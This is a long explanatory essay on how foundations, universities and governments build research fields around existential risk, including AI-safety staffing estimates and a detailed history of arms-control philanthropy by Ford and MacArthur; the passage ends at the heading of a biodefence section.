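# How universities, funders and governments steer researchers towards existential risk

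## What it means to steer research talent

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nuclear war is the oldest man-made example. Smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Engineered pathogens are a newer example. Biologists have warned in particular about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet built. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could also pose an existential risk if people lose control of systems more capable than they are, or if a small group uses such systems to take power permanently.

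Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. These figures appear in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. Both groups answered before ChatGPT came out and might well give different numbers now.

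For decades, foundations, universities and governments that took such risks seriously have tried to get more able people to work on them. This is called field-building, which means deliberately enlarging or shaping a research field by funding its people, posts, courses, meetings and institutions. An early example is the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. They are among the historical examples in *History of Philanthropy*, a list of studies that Coefficient Giving, a large American funder, has supported. According to Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving*, the funder's staff also helped convene the scientists who examined the danger of mirror bacteria and then published their work in *Science*. For AI, the definition in the EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* covers anything aimed at "growing, shaping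 or otherwise improving" AI safety as an intellectual community. A typical example would be paying a physics graduate to spend three months on AI safety research under a mentor.

Philanthropists outside this area use the word a little differently. Bridgespan's *Field Building for Population-Level Change* (2020) defines a field as the people and organisations working on a common social problem, and field-building as whatever drives their progress "toward impact at scale". It explicitly excludes academic disciplines. Funders of existential-risk work want both an academic discipline and a safer world, but a field can gain professors, journals and students without making any catastrophe less likely.

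### Why few researchers would choose these topics unprompted

Scientists need to publish steadily to build a career, and the safest way to do so is to add to what their discipline already knows. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, tried to measure how strongly scientists favour this approach. They took about 6.5 million abstracts from the biomedical literature and built a network in which two chemicals are linked if they appear in the same article. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in new articles repeated a known pairing. Over the same period, the number of unexplored pairings grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones, but researchers did not become correspondingly more inclined to try new pairings.

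Bold papers were cited more. Articles that only repeated known links averaged 8.38 citations, articles with a new link 11.00, and articles that introduced a new chemical 12.90. But a project can also fail and yield no article. A project's expected citations are its chance of success multiplied by the average citations for that type of article, so a new-chemical project does as well as a safe one only if it succeeds at least 65% as often (8.38 divided by 12.90). Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that new-chemical projects succeed that often, and concluded that a scientist who wants as many citations as possible does better with safe projects. Their conclusion depends on a guess about success rates, which they could not check because a database of publications does not record failed projects.

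*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) uses an economic model to explain why the scientific community does not simply reward risky research more. In the model, nobody can observe how hard a researcher works or how risky the chosen project is, so a failure may come from a risky project or from idleness. Protecting researchers who fail weakens their incentive to work, but rewarding only results leads them to choose projects that reliably produce some.

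Neither paper concerns existential risk. A chemist who tries an unusual compound still has journals, colleagues and a hiring committee that understands the attempt, but one who leaves chemistry to study how civilisation might end has none of these, at least in the new field's early years. Foster and colleagues also found that prize winners take more risks than ordinary scientists, and they suggest that the hope of an extraordinary success explains why scientists take such risks at all. In existential-risk research, an extraordinary success is a disaster that does not happen, which a prize committee would have trouble recognising.

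Markets do not fill the gap either. Everyone benefits from an averted pandemic, whether or not they paid to avert it, so no firm can charge them for it. 80,000 Hours adds that AI companies face pressure to develop products quickly without fully accounting for the risks to others, and that politicians focus on the next election. The charity exists to move people into this kind of work, so it has an interest in calling the work neglected, but its point about incentives is standard economics and does not rely on the charity's authority.

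The argument has weakened for AI. A chatbot that reliably does what its developer intends is a better product as well as a safer one, and the large AI companies now employ their own safety researchers. But work that would slow a product down, or that concerns systems nobody sells yet, still has no customer.

### The instruments

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), studied how earlier funders and activists had tried to build eight new fields, including bioethics, American geriatrics, the conservative legal movement and cryonics. He reports in his summary that people had already tried most of the obvious methods (workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres and calls for proposals) and that these often worked. Eight cases, studied to varying depth, are not enough to estimate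 a success rate. The list is still a fair inventory of what an institution can do, and each method acts on a different part of a career.

An endowed centre or chair creates lasting research posts. A donor gives a university a capital sum, and the income from it pays for a professor or a small institute. Students then have someone to study under and a job they can hope to get. As the host institution, the university controls the centre's hiring and rules, and it can close the centre even if donors are willing to keep funding it.

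A targeted grant is research money offered only for a topic the funder has named, rather than one the scientist proposes. It changes which projects people who already have posts and laboratories can afford to run. They don't need years of training first, so the effect can come quickly, but it can also end quickly because they may go back to their old topics when the money stops. The grant must outweigh the switching cost, which is what a researcher loses in time, skill, standing and output by moving to a new topic.

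Doctoral fellowships reach people before they have settled on a speciality and commit them for several years. Training fellowships last only weeks or months, and pay newcomers to do research under a mentor. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes that take outsiders, put them in a cohort with a curriculum or a mentor, and pay a stipend or cover the costs. Most don't require a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning. This makes the field easier to enter, since a software engineer of thirty-five can try the work without first spending five years on a degree. AI companies run such programmes too. Anthropic, for example, offers a residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders.

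Courses and student groups come earlier still. They introduce students to new topics and people, and they cost little more than an organiser's time, so a funder can afford many that produce no results.

Governments can hire researchers themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, employs its own scientists, as do state laboratories that work on defences against biological weapons. Direct hiring creates new jobs, and it can give researchers access to things universities rarely have, such as classified intelligence or unreleased company models. It also makes the field depend on the priorities of whoever is in office.

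### Who does the steering

Private foundations have been the most persistent actors, because they can pay for research on a topic before it has academic standing or can win votes. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, appears most often in the recent history. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set it up. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund that has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million, separately from the organisation's dedicated funds for AI and biosecurity. The fund supports research fellowships, field-building, and students and professionals who want to change careers. Coefficient Giving calls grants meant to bring more talent into work on catastrophic risks "capacity building". The fund's target is broader than existential risk and would include a pandemic that collapsed the world economy,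 even if humanity later recovered.

The same fund also supports projects that strengthen effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Many of its members concluded that reducing existential risk does the most good, and the movement has supplied much of the money and many of the recruits for that work. 80,000 Hours grew out of the movement and is named after the number of hours in a working life.

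Universities house the centres, award the degrees and give a new field the standing it lacks. They seldom start the effort to steer researchers, and they have their own standards for good scholarship. Governments enter late and with far more money, usually after a shock such as an attack or a sudden technical advance. AI companies are unusual because they build the technology the field worries about, fund some of the research on its dangers and hire many of the people others trained.

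### How many people work on AI safety

The usual estimate of the number of people working on AI safety is 1,100 full-time equivalents, with two half-time researchers counted as one. It comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. The author searched for organisations that work on AI safety, partly with an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. The technical list had 70 organisations, 68 of them still active, with about 620 full-time equivalents, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute. A separate list for policy, governance and advocacy had 45 organisations and 489 full-time equivalents.

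Technical staff grew by about 21% a year, according to the curve that the author fitted to the years from 2010 to 2025. Extrapolating at that rate gives just under 800 by the end of 2026. The author's 2022 estimate was 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. An increase from 100 to the 489 full-time equivalents on the newer non-technical list, in three years, is hard to believe. Organisations founded by 2022 account for 294 of the 489. Some of them may have grown since, but much of the apparent growth probably comes from counting more organisations.

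Individual entries may be too low or too high. The count lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but one of the center's researchers would have said 18. It lists 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where perhaps a quarter of the work concerns the most advanced AI. Many Chinese groups are missing. 80,000 Hours considers the total too low because the count includes only organisations that label their work AI safety. Its own guess is "a few thousand". Even that would roughly match the staff of one conservation charity, the Nature Conservancy, which has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

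These discrepancies stem from an unsettled definition of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the field should include every project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, including work on bias and breaches of privacy. They find that people in the field often use the name only for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. The figure of 1,100 is far too low under the inclusive definition. The narrower usage is better suited to existential risk, and under it the figure is good enough to show that there are hundreds of technical researchers, perhaps a few thousand, but not tens of thousands.

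The safety field's growth also needs to be compared with growth in the rest of AI. One reader of the count pointed out that OpenAI alone had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and guessed that the workforce making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If so, the safety field was shrinking as a share of the AI field even though it was growing fast.

### Moving, staying and doing better

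To judge whether steering worked, we need to know whether people moved into the topic, whether they stayed, and whether the move was an improvement on what they would otherwise have done. A headcount cannot show this.

Movement is the easiest to observe, either from job titles or by comparing the subjects of a scientist's papers before and after a grant. Persistence means that a change in what people work on outlasts the funding that caused it. Nobody can measure it until the funding has ended, and by then the funder has often lost interest in paying to do so.

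The last question requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the programme. The difference is the programme's counterfactual effect. If 60 graduates of a fellowship go into AI safety and 50 of them would have done so anyway, the effect is 10 people. The most common mistake is to overlook a selection effect, an apparent result that comes from whom a programme admitted or surveyed rather than from what it did. For example, if a course admits only students who already worry about pandemics, their worry at the end is not evidence that the course caused it. Comparing the people a programme admitted with those it narrowly rejected gives a better estimate, and choosing among qualified applicants by lottery gives a better one still. Some funders ask graduates what changed their careers, which gives the graduates' own estimate of the counterfactual.

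Even a reliable estimate of who moved would not show whether the move did any good. The new recruit may fill a post that an equally able person would have taken. The old field also loses a researcher, and how much that matters depends on how large one thinks the risks in each field are. Critics of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants object to where the grants have moved researchers. According to Wikipedia, they say the money is "absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity" for the sake of an extremely unlikely kind of catastrophe.

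## Arms control: foundations create a research field and then leave it, 1945 to 2026

In the early 1970s Paul Doty, a biochemist at Harvard, and McGeorge Bundy, the president of the Ford Foundation, feared that nuclear arms control would soon run out of experts. Arms control means negotiated limits on weapons, such as a cap on missiles or a ban on test explosions, whereas disarmament means getting rid of the weapons. The Americans who knew how to design such limits belonged to the generation of the Second World War, and Doty and Bundy saw no younger people ready to replace them. *Our History*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, which Doty later founded, says that universities were not teaching the subject at all, which is nearly right, though Stanford had started a class in 1970.

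Until then, much of the money for security research at American universities had come from the government, often in secret. The CIA and its wartime predecessor paid for work mainly at Princeton and Yale. In 1946 the US Army Air Forces started the project that became the RAND Corporation, and scholars such as the strategist Thomas Schelling moved between RAND and their universities. From 1960 a group of physicists known as Jason spent their summers advising on military technology, including an electronic barrier to detect and destroy troops moving into South Vietnam. Universities did not always want this work. In 1951 Yale's president objected to the "policy-relevant" research at the university's Center of International Studies, so the centre and many of its professors moved to Princeton with Rockefeller Foundation money.

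Bundy was well placed to try something more open, having been a dean at Harvard and then President Kennedy's national security adviser. Ford had also already paid for an arms-control study group of Harvard and MIT professors in the early 1960s. According to legend at the Harvard centre, Doty and Bundy sketched their plan on a napkin over a pitcher of martinis in Aspen, Colorado. Bundy made the plan a personal priority and bypassed the foundation's usual procedures. In March 1973 Ford's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security and arms control, of which Harvard received $3 million. Cornell received $400,000 over five years, and other early grants went to MIT and to the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva.

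Harvard spent much of its share on people at the start of their careers. It supported 11 graduate and postdoctoral fellows in 1973–74 and 21 research fellows the following year, and more than 400 fellows spent time there over the next 25 years. By its fiftieth anniversary in 2023, the centre counted more than 1,400 alumni, including faculty, students and staff as well as fellows.

Stanford's programme grew out of the teach-ins against the Vietnam War. According to Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), a political scientist, a physicist and a law professor noticed that the protesting students knew little about war or how governments make security policy, and designed a course for them. Ford paid for a textbook in 1973 and for five years of training and research from 1974. In 1978 it offered endowment money, which Stanford finished matching in 1983. The same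 year Carnegie Corporation of New York, another large foundation, gave the centre a grant to bring in mid-career scientists. This differed from Harvard's approach because these scientists already had a discipline and a reputation and needed time to learn a second subject.

Parts of the field existed before Ford's grant. Franklin Long, a chemist who had worked on arms control under Eisenhower and Kennedy, founded Cornell's Peace Studies Program in 1970, three years before the grant. Its first project was a study of civilian casualties in the American air war in Indochina. The Vietnam War had already pushed scholars at Cornell and Stanford towards the subject, and Ford's money let them hire, train and plan for longer than a year at a time. The grant probably made the most difference at Harvard, where it paid for a new centre.

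### MacArthur pays for "rude questions"

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation set up its programme on international peace and security in 1984. Kennette Benedict, who later ran the programme, explains why in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* (Benedict, Platz and Schlater), a conversation with two of the foundation's staff. Many young people had avoided security studies after Vietnam because they disliked American policy, and those who remained in the field thought mostly about deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Jerome Wiesner, a member of MacArthur's board, wanted to bring in graduate students and postdoctoral fellows because they would ask "rude questions" that established scholars would have to answer.

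MacArthur spread its money much more widely than Ford had. It paid for fellowships at major universities, supported scholars elsewhere through the Social Science Research Council, and funded individual journalists, activists and independent analysts. Ruth Adams, a former editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the programme's first director, gave $133 million to 655 recipients in seven years, an average of about $200,000 each. They included Harvard, Cornell and Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. Adams also encouraged anthropologists, sociologists and literary scholars to study security.

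Some of the physicists whom MacArthur supported were activists as well as researchers. They had moved into arms control and now steered other scientists away from weapons work. Experts at Cornell concluded that President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, would not work and would make nuclear reductions harder. With colleagues at the University of Illinois, they organised a national boycott of the plan. By 1987 more than half of the physicists at the 20 leading American physics departments had pledged not to work on it.

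### What the alumni did

The best-known alumni became US secretaries of defence. William Perry of Stanford held the post in the 1990s, and Ashton Carter, who spent much of his career at the Harvard centre, took it in 2015. Cornell was better known for critics of the arms race, including the astronomer Carl Sagan.

Supporters of the field usually cite the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme as its greatest achievement. When the Soviet Union broke up, its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were spread across several new states, and some of the weapons were poorly guarded. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar got Congress to pay for securing and dismantling them. The Belfer Center calls the law that created the programme "a direct result of our work". Benedict claims less for MacArthur. She recalls that the foundation had paid Carter, Perry and others to develop the idea that rival countries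 could make themselves safer by solving problems together. She also recalls that experts it supported discussed the idea with Nunn and Lugar at a gathering for members of Congress. She places that gathering around 1992, but Congress passed the first Nunn-Lugar act in December 1991, so either her date is slightly off or the meeting helped develop a programme that already existed.

A third account, *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, credits talented people at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution with the plan for securing loose Soviet weapons. It is by Michael Krepon, a veteran arms controller at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that MacArthur and Carnegie had supported. All three accounts come from people who gave or received the money, but they agree on who did the work. Some of the people they credit went on to run the policy, so the field probably made a real contribution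 to it.

The claim that foundations helped to end the Cold War is much weaker. Mitchel Wallerstein, once a vice-president at MacArthur, said in 2001 that many analysts thought private support "probably did not have a major impact" (quoted in Persbo and Seyle, *Reclaiming Relevance*, 2025). Quite possibly, the scholars did little to end the Cold War but had a usable plan ready when it ended.

Foundations also compete for credit. Benedict describes MacArthur's 1984 grant to the Harvard centre as some of its first funding, although Ford had given it $3 million eleven years earlier. The alumni's success is probably partly a selection effect, because Harvard chose ambitious fellows with good prospects in Washington.

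### The money goes first, then the subject

In 1984, 75 foundations were making grants in international security. By 1988 there were 55, and by 1994 there were 25. Persbo and Seyle take these figures from Wallerstein as well. Of the 50 foundations that stopped, 20 had done so by 1988, before the Berlin Wall fell. The end of the Cold War, which is the usual explanation, therefore does not account for the whole decline. Some funders thought that arms control had stalled. Others doubted that their grants had made a difference, and in the 1990s civil wars and terrorism began to look more urgent.

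Ford turned to social justice and education in the United States. The W. Alton Jones Foundation, another important nuclear funder, left the field in the following decade. The Hewlett Foundation entered in 2008 with what it called a time-limited effort and made its last nuclear grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). MacArthur stayed, but added migration, refugees and sustainability to its programme and ended its general support for the Cornell centre.

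The university centres outlived the boom by studying other subjects. In 1998 Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control replaced "Arms Control" in its name with "Cooperation", and it has since added research on civil wars, terrorism, cybersecurity, migration and public health. Harvard's centre received a new endowment from the Belfer family in 1997 and took the family's name. In the 2000s its researchers worked on terrorism, energy and the rebuilding of a New Orleans neighbourhood after Hurricane Katrina.

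The centres have lasted half a century as institutions. It is harder to judge whether the topic has lasted, because an endowment keeps a centre open without binding it to its original subject. Nuclear research continued at both universities. CISAC's *Scott Sagan named Inaugural Harry Frank Guggenheim Fellow* (September 2026) reports that one of the Stanford centre's senior scholars has taken up a fellowship in nuclear ethics. But a young researcher who arrives there today can spend a whole career on cyberattacks or migration, which is not what Doty and Bundy intended.

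Peace research institutes in Oslo, Stockholm, Copenhagen, Frankfurt and Hamburg opened during the 1960s and kept going after the Cold War. A survey from around 2000 found that European programmes tended to have their own faculty and enough money for steady academic work, which their North American counterparts often lacked. No American government, federal or state, supported anything comparable. Congress created the United States Institute of Peace in 1984, but in its early years it did little beyond paying for doctoral fellowships.

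### Promises that universities made to funders

Ford had foreseen that universities might lose interest. As its first grant to Cornell ran out in 1978, it offered $500,000 towards a permanent endowment for the Peace Studies Program if Cornell added $250,000 of its own and gave the programme $30,000 a year on top of the endowment's income. Cornell also had to increase the annual payment as the university's operating budget grew.

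Cornell's president, Frank Rhodes, accepted and wrote to Bundy that the university would also look for additional endowment. If the $750,000 fund paid out 5% a year, or $37,500, the $30,000 supplement would have increased the programme's income by four-fifths. Adjusted for inflation alone, $30,000 in 1978 was worth nearly $150,000 in 2025.

Cornell never paid the supplement. In 1983, after Judith Reppy of the Peace Studies Program found the correspondence, Robert Barker, a university vice-president, drafted a memo suggesting that Cornell might be "delinquent" on the promise of more endowment and wrote, "We have not done this." Members of the programme pressed later administrators to acknowledge the debt, without success. The members have a stake in the dispute, but Barker was writing for the university's side. Cornell has provided office space and administrative help through a larger centre,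 though less of both over time. The programme continues as the Judith Reppy Institute for Peace and Conflict Studies and still holds its weekly seminar.

Ford could have threatened to ask for its money back, but by the time the breach was clear, Bundy had left, the staff who remembered the bargain were leaving, and the foundation was losing interest in the subject. Funders set such conditions to protect a programme after they leave, when they have the least reason to enforce them. Stanford took endowment money from Ford in the same year and did match it, so the outcome seems to have depended mostly on the host institution.

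MacArthur tried another way to get lasting commitments from universities. In 2002 it offered to fund the first years of posts in which physicists, biologists and other natural scientists would teach and study security policy as a main part of their job, if the university then kept the posts permanently. Many recipients used the money for posts that already existed, which freed up the university's own money and added no new scientists to the field, although it may have protected some posts from cuts. Cornell, which had ignored Ford's conditions, kept to MacArthur's. With its provost's support, it created a new post shared between Peace Studies and the Department of Science and Technology Studies. This suggests that a supportive provost can matter more than the wording of a contract.

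### A $100 million bet

In 2014 Julia Stasch became president of MacArthur and began to cut back its 18 programmes. Under her the foundation concentrated on four "Big Bets", large programmes with ambitious goals and end dates. One of them, Nuclear Challenges, aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium that could be used in weapons, and to eliminate the world's stocks. Between October 2014 and June 2020, MacArthur made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations.

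The foundation hired ORS Impact, a Seattle consultancy, to check whether the plan was working. ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) sets out the chain of events MacArthur was counting on. Grants would pay for policy research, for unofficial talks between experts and officials of rival countries, and for training. Officials would become better informed and keep talking to one another. By 2025 the system of treaties and norms that restrains nuclear weapons would be stable, and by 2030 governments would negotiate a global agreement to stop making weapons material and get rid of their existing stocks.

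The evaluators found good evidence for the early steps. Grantees had produced credible proposals, reached senior officials and kept conversations going while relations between governments worsened. They had also contributed to a few decisions, including the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and research into running American submarines on uranium unsuitable for bombs. But the evaluators saw no "clear line of sight" from this work to a stable treaty system by 2025, let alone a global agreement. The United States had withdrawn from three important agreements in the meantime, and the evaluators judged the system "considerably weaker" than when the programme began.

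Stocks of weapons material had hardly changed. The estimated world total of highly enriched uranium fell from 1,370 tonnes in 2015 to 1,315 in 2019, a change smaller than the margin of error on either figure. Plutonium rose from 505 to 520 tonnes. The evaluators could not connect the grants with either change.

The evaluators offered several explanations: a hostile political climate, gaps in their own data, and flaws in the plan itself. MacArthur had relied on an "inside game" of informing officials, but presidents and ministers made the decisions, and its grantees rarely met them. Several grantees had known little about the strategy when they received their money. To improve the programme, the evaluators suggested closer coordination among grantees, a clearer idea of what a stable treaty system would look like, and some public engagement to support the work with officials, but MacArthur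 closed the programme.

The MacArthur Foundation told grantees in early 2021 that it would leave the field after a last round of grants. *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation's summary of the programme, gives the missing line of sight as the main finding against continuing. John Palfrey had succeeded Stasch in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme, had left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund, a smaller nuclear funder. Some people in the field think the decision owed more to the lack of anyone inside the foundation to defend the programme than to the evaluation.

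Daryl Kimball runs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that MacArthur supported. In the association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, he said he could not see why the foundation had not chosen a more achievable nuclear goal. Krepon rejected the whole test. In his view, such dangers need managing year after year, and every year without a nuclear war is a success for the people who work to prevent one.

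Neither Krepon's standard nor MacArthur's, though, measures what difference the grants made. By Krepon's standard, a funder would succeed in almost any year, whatever it paid for, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. MacArthur's standard required Washington and Moscow to agree to give up their weapons material, which no think tank could bring about, so the failure to meet it is little evidence of whether keeping several hundred experts at work was worth $20 million a year.

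Palfrey defended the withdrawal on practical grounds. "No foundation enjoys ending a program," he told Inside Philanthropy, a trade publication, but one that never does so cannot take up anything new. The article, *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, also reports his hint that MacArthur might return to peace and security with a different approach. The foundation did not leave for lack of money. Its *Transparency for Accountability* reports that it spent about $647 million on charitable work in 2025, some $190 million more than budgeted.

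### How much of the field's money came from MacArthur

Estimates of how much funding the field stood to lose differ. Alexandra Toma ran a network of peace and security funders and had access to its grant data. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) puts private grants for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million, or 32%. MacArthur estimated its own share at around 45%.

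Part of the difference comes from how one counts the years. Toma's $15 million is an average for 2014 to 2020, and the programme's $100.8 million spread over those seven years comes to $14.4 million a year. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* gives about $20 million a year since 2015, which is roughly the same sum spread over five years. If MacArthur gave $20 million and everyone else gave the remaining $32 million in Toma's total, its share was 38%.

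The rest of the difference probably comes from what each estimate covers. MacArthur's 45% covers philanthropic money for civil-society groups, mainly in the United States, while Toma's total covers all private nuclear funding. MacArthur plausibly supplied between a third and two-fifths of all private nuclear money, and perhaps nearly half of what reached American non-profit groups.

Organisations depended on MacArthur's funding to very different degrees. The Arms Control Association, which had a staff of eleven or twelve, received $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget from MacArthur. John Tierney, director of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told supporters that the Center had lost $335,000 a year, but he later described it as "very stable". Toma's data also showed that some groups had few other large funders, and these were the most vulnerable.

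### Did the experts leave?

The MacArthur Foundation spent about $30 million on its closing grants between 2021 and 2023, making 52 grants by its own count. The largest share, $12.8 million, went to ten established organisations as flexible money to use while they looked for new donors. Another $5.5 million went to bringing new people into the field. The remaining grants supported research that questioned deterrence and work on the security risks of new nuclear power stations.

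Toma still wrote in June 2022 that she had "very high confidence" that MacArthur's withdrawal would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Her own budget figures suggest a milder outcome. Longview Philanthropy, a newer funder with roots in effective altruism, expected to give about $10 million a year, so the shortfall after 2023 would be around $5 million, or roughly a tenth of the field's private money. Toma argued that the kind of money mattered as well as the amount. MacArthur's grants were large, ran for several years and came with few restrictions, and an organisation needs grants like that to promise anyone a career. She was also writing to persuade new donors to step in, which gave her a reason to describe the danger in strong terms.

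The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) provides the best evidence on what happened. Its evaluators interviewed 68 grantees, experts and funders between December 2022 and July 2024. Nearly half of the ten established organisations had found some replacement money, but most worried about keeping up their usual work, and a couple thought that they or the whole field were in crisis. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of scarce funding and poor working conditions. If this was common, MacArthur's exit undid part of what its final grants had paid for.

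These are impressions from interviews, without a count of nuclear-policy jobs before and after the exit. They are consistent with a field that is shrinking because newcomers give up while senior people keep their posts, but they do not show a mass departure, and Toma's forecast remains unproven. Persbo and Seyle, writing in May 2025, describe a "funding crisis" and few new people or ideas coming in. They work for PAX sapiens, which makes grants in this area and runs its own nuclear programme.

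Some private money has come back. In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation, by then the largest private funder of nuclear policy, announced a joint fund of $10.2 million over two years with Longview, PAX sapiens, Founders Pledge (which advises wealthy entrepreneurs on giving) and an anonymous donor. That is $5.1 million a year, almost exactly the gap Toma had predicted. But she had already counted Longview's giving when she calculated the gap, so some of this money may not be new.

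Carnegie has since renamed itself the Andrew Carnegie Foundation. A new head of its international programme took over in 2026 with a yearly budget of more than $70 million, according to The NonProfit Times' *Tepperman New VP At Carnegie Corporation*, though that covers all of peace and security. The foundation's latest request for applications, *International Program Call for Proposals* (October 2026), concerns peacebuilding and mediation. Ploughshares is still active and was asking for year-end gifts in November 2026.

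### Government money

Many organisations turned to governments as foundations withdrew, but government money came with its own conditions. In 2008 the Pentagon launched the Minerva Research Initiative to fund university social science relevant to American security. It spent $15 million to $20 million in a typical year and as much as $46.8 million in 2024. These sums were trivial for the Pentagon, but they gave some junior professors a million dollars for a single project. Critics, especially anthropologists, feared that scholars would choose their questions to suit the military. Minerva never focused on existential risk, but it shows what can happen when a defence ministry becomes a field's main funder.

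The political scientist Jason Lyall used a Minerva grant to study air strikes in Afghanistan and Iraq. He found that insurgent attacks became more frequent and deadlier near bombed areas after the strikes. After one briefing, some members of the audience were unexpectedly pleased, because the attacks were so regular that the air force could use them to predict where to strike next. They offered him better data if he would run his analysis in close to real time, but he declined. He had been free to reach an unwelcome conclusion, but he could not control how his funder's colleagues wanted to use it. After WikiLeaks published secret military files in 2010, his permission to work with the Pentagon's declassified records was also frozen for nearly a year.

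The Pentagon ended Minerva in 2025. In March of that year, the Trump administration dismissed most of the staff of the United States Institute of Peace, and in April it proposed merging two of the State Department's arms-control and nonproliferation bureaus. Kimball's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (Arms Control Association, 2025) places these changes at the end of a long decline. President Kennedy created a semi-independent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Kimball credits with making the test-ban treaty of 1963 and the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 possible. Congressional Republicans forced the agency into the State Department in 1997, and a further merger of bureaus followed in 2005.

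Government decisions of this kind can easily outweigh anything foundations do. Hinderstein (2025) reports in *Cutting Nuclear Nonproliferation Funding Will Undermine U.S. National Security* that Congress moved $185 million out of a programme at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after American warheads and works to stop others from acquiring nuclear weapons. That is nearly four times what all private funders gave to nuclear issues in a year. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Any replacement would need negotiators and verification experts, but the institutions that used to train and employ them have shrunk.

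### Which questions the foundations would pay for

Some scholars in the field object less to the foundations' departure than to how they acted while they were funding it. These critics see arms control as a conservative choice from the start. The agreements of the 1970s set rules for an arms race in which both sides went on to accumulate tens of thousands of warheads, and the critics argue that foundations made disarmament look unserious by paying for research on such agreements. Of the American centres that Ford funded in 1973, only Cornell's had "peace" in its name, and its founders had chosen the word deliberately.

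The most specific evidence dates from 2015. Judith Reppy and Catherine Kelleher, a political scientist, had run a project on the complete elimination of nuclear weapons, with initial support from Carnegie. They later recalled that when they asked MacArthur to fund its continuation, the staff told them to change the subject from "Nuclear Disarmament" to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers". Research on stability at low numbers examines how countries could safely deter one another with far fewer weapons, so it assumes they will keep some. This is the applicants' account, but it fits the foundation's *Enhancing Nuclear Security* (2014), which lists preventing nuclear terrorism and promoting "stabilizing nuclear weapons reductions" as aims.

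The foundation's preference was defensible. Schelling, by then a Nobel laureate, argued that a world without nuclear weapons might be less stable than one in which every attacker expected to be destroyed in return. A funder that hopes to influence officials will also favour proposals that officials might adopt. But a foundation that supplies more than a third of a field's money can settle a scholarly argument by declining to pay one side. Kelleher and Reppy had got their start from a different funder, but as the number of foundations fell, dissenters had fewer funders to turn to.

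Some of the evidence goes against the critics. MacArthur's early grants went to Ellsberg and to opponents of Reagan's missile defences, who were not safe choices. Some members of CISAC, an establishment centre, also became abolitionists. Perry was one of four former senior officials who publicly called for a world free of nuclear weapons in 2007, and several CISAC scholars have worked towards the same end.

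New donors brought new arguments about independence. Between 2015 and 2019, foundations set up by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, who wanted the United States to fight fewer wars abroad, spent about $25 million on university centres for international security. Harvard and MIT accepted $3.7 million in 2017. Steven Miller, who directed the security programme at Harvard's centre, defended the decision, saying the money would otherwise go to less competent or less scrupulous scholars. At Cornell, Reppy and her colleagues refused to apply, partly because the Koch foundation had a reputation for attaching political conditions.

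MacArthur's closing grants included $4.3 million to challenge deterrence directly, and part of that money created a Research Network on Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence. The foundation placed the network in Harvard's Managing the Atom project, which had received about $20 million from MacArthur over the years and had worked mainly within the theory that the network was meant to question. The network still brought in people from outside the usual circle. When the MacArthur Foundation evaluation appeared in November 2024, the programme had closed, its researchers were still working on their new scholarship, and American policy was moving towards building more weapons.

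## Biodefence: a government redirects microbiologists after 2001

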